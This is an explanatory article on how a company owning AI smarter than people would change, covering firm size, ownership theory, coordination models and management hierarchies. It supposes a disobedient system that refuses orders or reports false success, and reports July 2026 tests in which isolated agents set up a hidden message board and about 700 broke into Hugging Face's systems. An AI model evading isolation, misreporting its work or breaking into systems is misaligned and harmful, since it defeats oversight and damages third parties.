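# How a company would change if it owned AI smarter than people at every intellectual task

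## What it means for a company to own a superintelligence

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that outperforms every human at every intellectual task, including coordinating with others. No company is publicly known to own one as of December 2026, but the largest AI companies are working towards it. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have started to ask how big a company that owned one would grow, how many managers it would keep, who would make its decisions, whether rivals could catch up, and who could restrain the people in charge. Because there is no real case to observe, the answers have to come from economic theory, corporate law, thought experiments and the experience of the AI companies, which already use strong models in their own work.

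Intellectual tasks include research, programming, legal drafting, negotiation and running a company, but not anything that needs hands, a factory or a licence.

### What counts as a superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Social skills matter a good deal to a company because selling, hiring and managing all depend on them.

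*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on work that can be split into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, much as humans do things that other animals cannot. The forms have different strengths. For example, someone thinking at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at the same time would find it only a little sooner than one.

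Bostrom rejected the claim some people make that corporations are already superintelligences, arguing that a company is not an intellect and that in many fields it performs much worse than a single brain. If the claim were true, owning a superintelligence would be nothing new, because companies already own other companies. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, allows that corporations come close to collective superintelligence, since a large staff can divide up the design of a smartphone or serve coffee in thousands of shops at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity.

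Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that whether a company can outperform its best employee depends on whether the task can be divided. Boeing designs a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have played only about as well as its strongest player, which was not enough to beat the world champion. Arbital adds that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, so companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee. Arbital gives no measurements to support this judgement. One reader of the AISafety.info article objected that organising ordinary minds cleverly enough might also produce speed or quality, though nobody has shown a company doing this. If Arbital is right, a superintelligence would add most to a company in work that large staffs do badly,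 such as strategy, quick decisions and problems that require a single hard insight.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. Under it, an ASI must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and must finish perhaps ten times sooner. They compare such a group to a large corporation or a whole research field. A company that owned an ASI in this sense would own a system that could out-think its entire workforce. The plainer definition only requires the system to beat each person individually, so a good team might still beat one running copy, and the owner would have to run more copies in response. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which the system alone does as well as the system plus a large group of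 people. They set it aside, partly because people are still needed to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile. Another reason to avoid this test when studying companies is that it would settle by definition whether any employee still has something to add.

Transformative AI is different from superintelligence, though writers often conflate them. The older definition of transformative AI concerns only its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Economists who study firms have given the term a more specific meaning. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs assume AI that surpasses human intellectual capacity in most domains and spreads easily, so that anyone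 can use it. Such AI is weaker than superintelligence, which surpasses people in all domains, but the difference in access matters more. If everyone can use the AI, Chatterji and colleagues expect firms to have trouble earning any profit from the ideas it produces. A company that alone owned a superintelligence would not have that trouble, or not at once, so results from one setting can't be applied to the other without further argument.

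"Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is a level below superintelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Legg ranks full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, above minimal AGI and below superintelligence.

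### Where AI stands in December 2026

Current models are hard to place on this scale because their abilities are so uneven. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, and proofs that separate major classes of algebraic computation. Genewein and colleagues list more commercial feats, such as moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafting the patches. In fields like these, the models exceed most or all experts. The leading companies also run unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell.

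AI is not yet better than people at everything. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still choose the problems, supply the opening strategies and work out what the results mean. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which presents an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, describes today's systems as still fairly poor at coordinating. Coordination is part of the definition of superintelligence and a large part of what a company does.

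### Four senses of owning

Owning a lathe means having it in the workshop, having the power supply that drives it, holding title to it, and having it cut when someone switches it on. Nobody bothers to distinguish these with a lathe, but with an AI system a company can easily have some without the others.

Owning a superintelligence can mean holding the model's weights, having the computing power to run them, having the legal right to decide how the model is used, or being able to make it do what the company wants. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model behaves. Different parties can hold the weights and the computing power because, as Genewein and colleagues stress, the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful computer, and anyone with the files can copy it perfectly, including its memory.

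A law firm that subscribed to a superintelligence over the internet would get excellent work from it, but would have neither the weights nor the chips, and could use the system only as its contract allowed. This access can be very valuable, but it isn't ownership in any of the four senses, except that the system follows the firm's instructions within limits that someone else has set.

A thief who copies a superintelligence's weights gets the whole model but not the data centre needed to run it. The theft still hurts the lawful owner, which no longer has exclusive possession of the model. Whether the thief can use the copy depends on access to chips, which are physical goods that a supplier or government can withhold. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026 after the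 United States tightened its export restrictions. A lawful owner that rents its computing power is similarly exposed, because it owns the weights but depends on another company for the hardware to run them.

A company may have the weights, the chips and undisputed legal title, but a system that does not obey. If its directors order a cheaper supply chain, the system might refuse, or report success while working towards something else. The company would legally own the system but have less control than a thief who had found some chips and whose stolen copy followed orders. A company fully owns a superintelligence only when it has the weights, the chips and legal title, and the system obeys it.

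### Why firms exist, and what ownership does

How a superintelligence would change a company depends on what companies are for. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why they exist when markets can coordinate production through prices. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. For long-term work, the buyer cannot say in advance what will be needed. So the parties form a firm, replacing many contracts with one under which a worker agrees, for pay, to follow directions within certain limits.

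The same comparison sets the firm's size. A firm keeps taking on activities until organising one more inside the firm costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm. Coase expected firms to reach that point because the person in charge manages less well, and makes more mistakes in allocating resources, as activities multiply. So firms will tend to be larger where organising costs are low and rise slowly, and where managers make fewer mistakes.

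A superintelligence in the manager's place would push firms to grow by lowering the cost of managing work internally. But it could equally find prices and negotiate contracts for almost nothing, which would favour small firms that buy what they need. Coase's reasoning identifies these two costs as the ones to compare, but it doesn't establish which would fall faster.

Half a century later, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart found a gap in the argument that a firm is limited by the capacity of the person at the top, since the owner could always hire another manager. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), they looked instead at what contracts leave out. In their example, a publisher has ordered a set number of copies of a book from a printer. New information then makes another print run profitable, but the contract doesn't cover one, so the right to decide belongs to whoever owns the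 press. They call this a residual right of control, the right to decide everything about an asset that no contract has given away, and they define ownership as having such rights.

They then show how ownership can do harm as well as good. Two managers sign a contract, and each then makes an investment that pays off mainly in dealings with the other. Later, they face decisions that the contract could not describe. In the paper's notation, manager *i* receives a benefit B*ᵢ*[a*ᵢ*, φ*ᵢ*(q₁, q₂)], where a*ᵢ* is the manager's own earlier investment, q₁ and q₂ are the later decisions about the two firms' assets, and φ*ᵢ* is the combined effect of those decisions on manager *i*. Whoever owns an asset chooses its q. The managers can still bargain at that stage, so they reach an efficient decision whoever the owner is, but the owner takes more of the gain. A manager who foresees this invests differently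 at the start. If one firm buys the other, the manager who loses control may invest too little, and the merger can leave both worse off.

A contract for access to an AI model, like the publisher's contract, lists what the customer may do. Unless the contract says otherwise, the owner keeps the right to retrain the model, withdraw it or lend it to the customer's competitor. If a law firm rebuilds its practice around the model, that investment weakens the firm's position when the terms are renegotiated.

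Two features of the theory fit a superintelligence badly. Grossman and Hart assume that both parties have the same information when they bargain, which is implausible if only one has a superintelligence advising it. They also treat ownership and control as the same thing. This is harmless for a printing press, which can't act against instructions, but a company could have the right to decide what an AI system does without the power to make it comply. They concede that control is never absolute even over ordinary machines, since a lender may forbid the sale of a machine that secures a loan and a government may take it by force.

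A branch of economics studies the gap between right and power. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Jensen built on the observation that individuals pursue their own objectives, and that the resulting conflicts impose costs on organisations. Jensen and Meckling called these agency costs in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). The teaching notes *Back to Jensen and Meckling* define them as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and a residual loss. Shareholders pay auditors to watch a chief executive, which is a monitoring cost. The executive accepts restrictions as a guarantee of good conduct, and what those restrictions cost is a bonding cost. Some decisions will still differ from the ones that would have served the shareholders best, and the residual loss is what shareholders forgo as a result.

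An AI system that acts for a company is an agent in this sense, and it could greatly raise or lower the total of these costs. Imas and colleagues point out that copies of one model can pursue a common objective, whereas human employees also look after their own careers. That would remove a good part of the usual cost. If the system's aims differ from the owner's, however, the people monitoring it will understand less than it does, and the residual loss could be larger than any that a human executive has caused.

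### What the answers depend on

Much therefore depends on whether the system is obedient. An obedient superintelligence is the most productive asset a company has ever had, and the interesting conflicts are among the people who want to direct it. If the system is disobedient, it is closer to a manager whom nobody can supervise or replace. Most economic models of AI and the firm assume obedience, often implicitly.

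The number of firms that have such a system matters just as much. A sole owner can choose between selling access and keeping the system for itself. If there are five owners, customers can make them compete, and more of the gains go to the customers. Genewein and colleagues expect suppliers of today's level of AI to become interchangeable and the work itself to become a commodity. If the same happened with superintelligence, a company's exclusive ownership would be temporary, and the outcome would depend on how long it lasted and what the company did in that time.

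The remaining condition is computing power, because an owner can copy the weights freely but still has to pay to run each copy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. On that trend, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They add that more advanced systems may need far more computing power, which could use up the savings. In that case, the company would have to ration the superintelligence among its departments, and whoever owned the chips could claim a large share of the superintelligence's earnings.

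## Firm size and the limits of coordination

A firm's coordination ceiling, or Coasean ceiling, is the size beyond which coordinating another worker costs more than that worker adds. It is named after Coase, who expected every firm to reach such a limit. A superintelligence coordinates better than any person, so a company staffed by copies of one might have a much higher ceiling, or none. In Imas and colleagues' model, the ceiling disappears, but only once AI coordination passes a threshold above the level of the best human coordinator.

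### Competence and coordination

In the model, every worker, human or AI, has a score for each task skill and for coordination. Competence is how well workers do the tasks themselves, and it determines a firm's output per worker at a given size. As the firm grows, output per worker changes according to coordination, which is how well the workers work together. The worked example has two task skills, coding and writing, and a firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its staff's average scores in them. The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average when the scores are uneven, so a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 rather than 5.

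For a firm of m workers with average coordination y∗, output per worker is

F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y∗) × 1/(1+m)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The constant φ, 1.75 in the example, sets how large that gain can be. The term (1+m)^(y∗) is what workers gain by building on their colleagues' output, and 1/(1+m) is what they lose as their attention spreads over more colleagues. The product of these last two terms shrinks as the firm grows if y∗ is below 1.

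Output per worker therefore rises, peaks and falls. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives φ/(1+m)² = (1−y∗)/(1+m), and so the best size is

m∗ = φ/(1−y∗) − 1

The example's coders and writers score 0.75 on coordination, so the best size for their firm is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six workers. Twelve coders produce 59.5 units in two firms of six but only 57.2 in one firm of twelve. At a score of 0.78, the average for everyone in the example, the best size is about seven. At 0.97, the score of the best human coordinators, it is about 57, and at 0.99 it is 174. The best size stays the same when workers become twice as good at their tasks and produce twice as much, because the formula does not include competence.

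When coordination is exactly 1, the formula has no finite value because its denominator is zero. Output per worker then keeps rising as the firm grows, towards a limit of about 5.75 times L. Above 1, the gain from building on colleagues' work outweighs the loss of attention at every size, so a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold supercooperative.

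The threshold is absolute, so an AI could coordinate better than every person and still fall below it. In the example, an AI that scored 0.98 on coordination and also beat everyone at coding and writing would outperform every human at everything the model measures, yet its best firm would have only 86 or 87 copies. Imas and colleagues avoid this case in their example by making the threshold part of their definition of ASI. If superintelligence means only being smarter than people at every intellectual task, it would raise the coordination limit on firm size without necessarily removing it.

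They do give reasons why AI might get past 1. Human attention and memory are finite, and people struggle to put much of what they know into words, whereas copies of one model can share their complete working state. They say that whether this is enough is an empirical question.

### Firm size, jobs and wages at four levels of AI

The example has fourteen people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing. Anyone who stays out of these firms gets an income of 0.25, and any firm can run as many AI copies as it likes for 1 each. Firms can sell in two markets. In the deep market, the price never falls below 0.3, however much firms sell. In the niche market, buyers pay nothing for output beyond 200 units.

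Before AI arrives, people do well by combining different skills. Coders earn 1.49 each on their own, but when they team up with writers, the team's competence rises from 1.8 to 5 and each of them earns 4.13. Coordinators would earn 0.70 alone but earn 2.41 in a team because they make everyone else more productive. Imas and colleagues call this combination of skills mosaic intelligence, and it is why a group of people can outperform an AI that is better on average than each of them.

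They then add AI at four levels, with these results:

| | Before AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent | Supercooperative | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI task skill | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Best size of an AI-only firm | – | 7 | 7 | no limit | no limit |
| Specialists with jobs (of 12) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coordinators with jobs (of 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.97 | 0 |
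| Specialist's wage | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinator's wage | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Minimal AGI here matches the average person working alone. Nobody loses a job, but pay falls because AI copies add to supply and lower the deep-market price from 0.3 to 0.2.

Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at both specialist work and coordination, yet the best AI-only firm still has seven copies of it. Coordinators now earn more than specialists, because coordinating a very productive AI team slightly better is worth a lot. The specialists move to the niche market.

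With supercooperative AI, one giant AI-only firm takes over the deep market, even though its copies are no better at coding or writing than the average person. About half of the coordinators' work disappears. With ASI, the giant firm remains and both coordinators are out of work. All twelve specialists keep jobs in the niche market because they cost about a quarter as much as an AI copy. They produce 165 of the 187 units sold there, but earn barely more than they would by staying at home. Imas and colleagues apply this result only to AI near the threshold and do not model employment as ASI improves further.

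Specialists' wages fall mostly because the price of what they make falls. Dividing each wage by the corresponding output price gives about 14 units of output in every column, so specialists can buy about as much of their own product as before, but far less of anything whose price has not fallen.

A firm with no coordination ceiling can still run out of customers, as the niche market shows. Even in the deep market, the advantage of size may be small. In the general version of the model, a very large firm's costs grow in proportion to output raised to the power 1/y∗. With coordination of 1.60, doubling output multiplies costs by about 1.54. With 1.05, the ASI case in the table, it multiplies them by 1.94, so the cost per unit falls by only 3 per cent. A modest extra cost of being large, such as stricter regulation, would cancel that saving.

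Imas and colleagues also find that firms can shrink again after the giant firm appears. If coordination keeps improving, each copy produces more, and fewer copies can supply everyone who wants to buy. A company could then supply a whole market with a smaller workforce than it once needed to supply part of one.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

In the model, people can lose their jobs because their firm replaces them or because it goes out of business. To show both, Imas and colleagues raise the income available outside these firms from 0.25 to 1, which is also the cost of an AI copy.

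In one case, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI task skill rises from 3 to 3.4. A single firm employing both people and AI serves the niche market. It starts with the equivalent of 4.6 specialists and gradually lets them go, with none left by the time AI skill reaches about 3.3.

In the other case, AI task skill stays at 4 while coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches 0.852, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms and all twelve lose their jobs at once. The AI firms that displace them have about eleven copies each, so sudden job losses do not require a giant firm or coordination near 1. Wages fall from 1.14 to 1 beforehand, which gives some warning that employment figures would not.

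Whether firms shift from people to AI gradually or suddenly depends on how well the two work in the same team. Mixing them lets each make up for tasks the other does badly, but it can also bring in workers who coordinate less well, which does more damage in a larger firm. If the benefit outweighs the damage, firms mix people and AI and adjust the proportions gradually. Otherwise, each firm is all human or all AI, and a small change in relative cost can close every human firm. As AI coordination improves, an economy can move from the first pattern to the second, so unemployment might rise slowly at first and then suddenly.

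### What these results depend on

The exact sizes and wages depend on the chosen formula, which Imas and colleagues call "a little 'ad hoc'". Nobody has measured φ, and a value of 3.5 would make the best size for a human firm thirteen workers instead of six. Their general theorems don't use this formula and assume only that output per worker has at most one peak as a firm grows, and that output eventually follows a power of firm size. If that power exceeds 1, a large enough market still concentrates.

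The finding that competence doesn't change the best firm size is closer to an assumption than a discovery, because it follows from assuming that the effects of scale depend only on the number of workers and their average coordination. If better engineers also wrote clearer specifications, which made a large team easier to run, gains in competence would raise the best size too.

The wages and jobs in the table come from numerical calculations that include searches for any new firm that could enter at a profit. The calculations allow fractions of firms, so an actual market the size of the niche market might look quite different. In the ASI case, for example, the AI output in that market comes from 0.12 of a firm of 3.7 copies.

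Of the model's assumptions, competitive markets fit a sole owner worst. Every firm in the model breaks even, including the giant one, because any rival can rent the same AI at the same price and undercut it. A company that alone owned a superintelligence would have no such rival. It might keep output low and prices high, and so be smaller than the giant firm in the model. The model can show why one firm might have the lowest costs, but not how much that firm would earn or how long its lead would last.

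The price of computing power in the model also stays the same however many copies a firm runs. A company running enough copies to supply a large economy would probably drive up the price of chips. Imas and colleagues give other reasons why a single all-encompassing firm is unlikely in practice: regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity constraints and rigid supply contracts.

### Larger firms or cheaper markets

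Hadfield and Koh (2025) reach a similar conclusion about concentration through a different argument. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, they argue that the obstacles to a firm's unlimited growth seem to come from people, not AI. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most dislike work, so someone has to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle train them not to shirk.

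Hadfield and Koh also see reasons for growth that the Imas model leaves out. An AI's work generates data that can improve it, and the firm can pass the improvement to every other copy. Skill in one field may carry over to others, which would encourage a firm to enter new industries. They cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which it becomes cheaper for one firm to maintain many unrelated capabilities. At some point, the economy in the model switches abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across industries.

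Large firms need not have market power. It is also hard to know what an AI agent is really optimising, and copies of the same agent may all make the same mistake at once, so their errors would not average out as those of a varied staff would. If this problem grew with the number of copies, it would be a new kind of coordination cost and might again limit the firm's size.

AI could instead make firms smaller by lowering the cost of using markets. According to Imas and colleagues, *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that remove the costs of finding trading partners and making contracts. If those costs fell far enough, a company would have little reason to do anything internally that an outside supplier could do.

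Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, consider both costs together and predict that the outcome will vary by industry. They start with the work of connecting suppliers. Linking each of 100 suppliers directly to every other means maintaining 4,950 connections, while linking them all through one shared protocol takes only 100. With such a protocol, a company could become the "headless" firm of the title, which buys most of its work from small specialised AI services and keeps only a thin layer that assigns tasks and checks results.

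They accept that AI also makes large firms easier to run, because less information gets lost between layers of management. In their account, whether firms grow or break up depends mainly on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. In stable fields such as logistics and manufacturing, they expect firms to grow because management costs less. In fast-moving fields such as law, medicine and software, they expect firms to break up, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. They also expect a few very large companies to run the systems that connect everyone else.

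The argument depends on checking being cheap. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers as bk^γ + dqk², where q is the share of suppliers whose work has to agree with that of others. The first term grows more slowly than k if γ is below 1, which would be the case if companies could reuse the same tests. The second term quadruples when k doubles. If many suppliers change the same accounts or medical records, the second term dominates and the work moves back inside one firm. Klein and Wieczorek assume that γ is below 1 and have not tested their prediction against data on firm sizes. They disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

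These predictions differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about which costs fall. In the Imas model, using the market costs nothing extra, so better AI can only change what happens inside firms. Shahidi and colleagues focus on the costs of using the market. Klein and Wieczorek assume that both internal and market costs fall, and add a third, the cost of staying up to date.

Firm size would also depend on who has the AI. Klein and Wieczorek assume that models on the open market improve too fast for any one company to keep up. The sole owner of a superintelligence would have the best model, and its AI could learn a new regulation once for all its copies, so specialists would lose most of their advantage. Its trading partners would still have to read, understand and trust a contract at human speed, or with weaker AI. Exclusive ownership should therefore lower the cost of organising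 work internally more than the cost of dealing with outsiders, which favours a larger firm. If everyone had a superintelligence, both sides of a contract could use one, and the case for smaller firms would be much stronger.

Liability is one consideration in either case. Klein and Wieczorek point out that the cost of a wrong payment or a bad contract grows with the value of the transaction, however cheap computing becomes. Someone has to bear that risk, and a large company may be better able to do so than a small AI service.

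### How well AI agents coordinate today

Present AI seems to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite experiments by Ord (2026) in which output grew with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents would raise output by about 39 to 60 per cent. They caution that this leaves out the value of finishing sooner, a major reason for using many agents.

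They also report that teams of AI agents fail on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, a range taken from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). They attribute the failures to agents working at cross purposes, losing context when handing over work and checking results badly. This overstates the role of coordination. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Cemri and colleagues attribute the largest share of failures, 42 per cent, to poor specification when the team is set up, such as ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles. They attribute 37 per cent to misalignment between agents and 21 per cent to faulty checking. But *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models alone will not fix all these problems, because even very able individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation.

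Imas and colleagues also draw on *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compares ways of organising agents. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and agents under a central coordinator 4.4 times. The number of reasoning turns also grew faster than the number of agents, roughly tripling when the team doubled. With a fixed computing budget, each agent had too little left for its own reasoning once a team had more than three or four members. This resembles the loss of attention in the Imas formula, although a company with plenty of computing power could run larger teams before reaching the limit.

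Recovering from mistakes seems to be harder for teams than avoiding them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines 3,211 failed runs and attributes them more to failures of repair, checking and agreement than to isolated first errors.

Another problem is that agents built on the same model tend to think alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and a warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The remedy can be as simple as giving each agent a different number. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026),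 where nine agents had to spread themselves over eight jobs, this raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.0 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. With a third model, Haiku, the agents made the same choice regardless.

More capable models do not automatically form better teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Reaching 95 per cent meant catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to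 sacrifice.

Teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. With the older Opus 4.1, it was about 5 points lower. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points, so the size of the gap on one task did not predict its size on the other.

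Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed because it lay outside their part of the job. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of that gap, but much less of the gap on the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety across the whole system and have the manager write a safety document first.

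The experiment measured which goal the teams favoured, not how much they produced. But it weakens the idea that copies of one model will automatically pursue a common objective. These agents had identical weights and the same overall goals, and dividing the work among them was enough to change the result. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

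*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents that served different people. In one of its four settings, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result when a single agent acted for everyone, but 30 per cent when each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

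This setting resembles both a market and a company whose departments each have their own agent. The results are therefore as much a problem for the Coasean singularity as for the giant firm, since agents with different clients failed to reach bargains that would have left the group better off. A single agent in charge did better, which is roughly Coase's explanation for why firms exist.

Better organisation closed much of the gap between teams and single agents. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight researchers outperformed the single agent, but those serving sixteen did not. In a simulated clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent without those instructions. Some of the apparent limit on AI coordination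 is therefore due to a lack of management, which a company can provide.

Evidence from companies is harder to interpret. Imas and colleagues cite a finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than others founded at the same time. They consider this consistent with their model, in which AI that is competent but coordinates poorly can make firms smaller. However, the model includes AI copies in firm size, while the start-up figure covers only people. A start-up with ten employees and a thousand agents would be small by headcount but large in the model. Klein and Wieczorek would also expect smaller start-ups, so the finding does not favour either theory.

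Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used many agents working together for its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But in an interview that Imas and colleagues cite, OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He gave most of the credit to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time.

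AI agents can also coordinate toward a goal their owner never chose. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate. The agents set up their own message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the test would grade them. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the model, better coordination always increases the firm's output, but for a real owner, better coordination would raise the coordination ceiling only if the agents were working together on their assigned job.

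## Managers, experts and the shape of the hierarchy

Many companies have layers because some people know more than others. In what economists call a knowledge hierarchy, workers solve the easy problems and pass the hard ones up to people who know more. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers review the contracts and take the questions they can't answer to the partners. In a company that owned a superintelligence, nobody would know more than the AI, so any human layers above the workers would need another justification.

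### Why experts sit above workers

The economist Luis Garicano set out the theory in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000). Matching problems with the people who can solve them is difficult because someone usually has to try a problem to find out whether it is hard, so a company can't simply send the hard ones straight to its experts. Garicano showed that it then makes sense for production workers to learn to solve the common problems and for specialists to deal with the exceptions.

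Suppose a company receives 100 problems a day and one person can attempt ten. Ten workers attempt them all and solve 80. They take the other 20 to an expert, who could solve 95 of the original 100. Each question takes her half as long as a fresh problem, so the 20 questions fill her day. She answers 15 of them, and the company solves 95 problems. If all eleven had worked alone, they would have attempted 110 problems and solved about 90. The expert would have needed ten days to attempt all 100 problems herself.

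Her time also limits the size of the team. If workers solve a share z of their problems, and a question takes a fraction h of the time needed for a fresh problem, one expert can support

n = 1/(h(1−z))

workers. In the example, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.2), or ten. If the workers learn to solve 90 per cent of their problems, they ask half as many questions, and the same expert can support twenty of them.

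### Adding AI to the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a two-layer version of this model. Firms turn computing power into AI agents that all have the same knowledge, and every firm can rent them at the same price. Autonomous agents can attempt problems or answer other workers' questions, while non-autonomous agents can only answer questions. A firm never uses the same AI in both layers, because an AI expert could not solve any problem that an AI worker could not.

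The effect of autonomous AI depends on where it would have fitted in the old hierarchy. If it knows about as much as a worker, it takes over routine work, and the best experts switch to supervising teams of AI agents. Some of the better workers take those experts' places, so the remaining workers get help from less knowledgeable people than before. If the AI knows as much as an expert, it answers workers' questions, and the weaker human experts move down to routine work. Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough, and anyone whose knowledge matches the AI's always loses.

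Non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most. It doesn't compete with them for routine work, and its advice is cheap because the computing power has no other use. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because some of that computing power goes unused.

This distinction may explain why the evidence on AI and jobs seems to conflict. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) lists many studies in which AI assistants help novices most. For example, in field experiments with 4,867 software developers, those using an AI coding assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks, and the less experienced gained more. But Garicano also cites payroll and vacancy data showing sharp declines since 2022 in entry-level roles in jobs exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired fewer juniors. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the studies of assistants measured AI as an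 adviser, while employers were already treating it as a basic worker. All of this evidence predates the AI agents of late 2026, which can often finish a day's work or more by themselves.

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) allow for several kinds of knowledge. They find that total labour income falls when AI improves in areas where it is still worse than people, and rises when it improves in areas where it is already better. If AI starts out behind in everything and improves gradually, labour income therefore falls before it rises.

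### An AI that knows more than the best expert

A superintelligence is the limiting case, in which the AI can solve every problem that any person can. The wages in the table come from the model's formulas, for a population whose knowledge is spread evenly from nothing to everything and with h equal to one half. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

| Problems the person can solve alone | Before AI | AI solves 85% | AI solves all, computing scarce | AI solves all but only advises | AI solves all, computing to spare |
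|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

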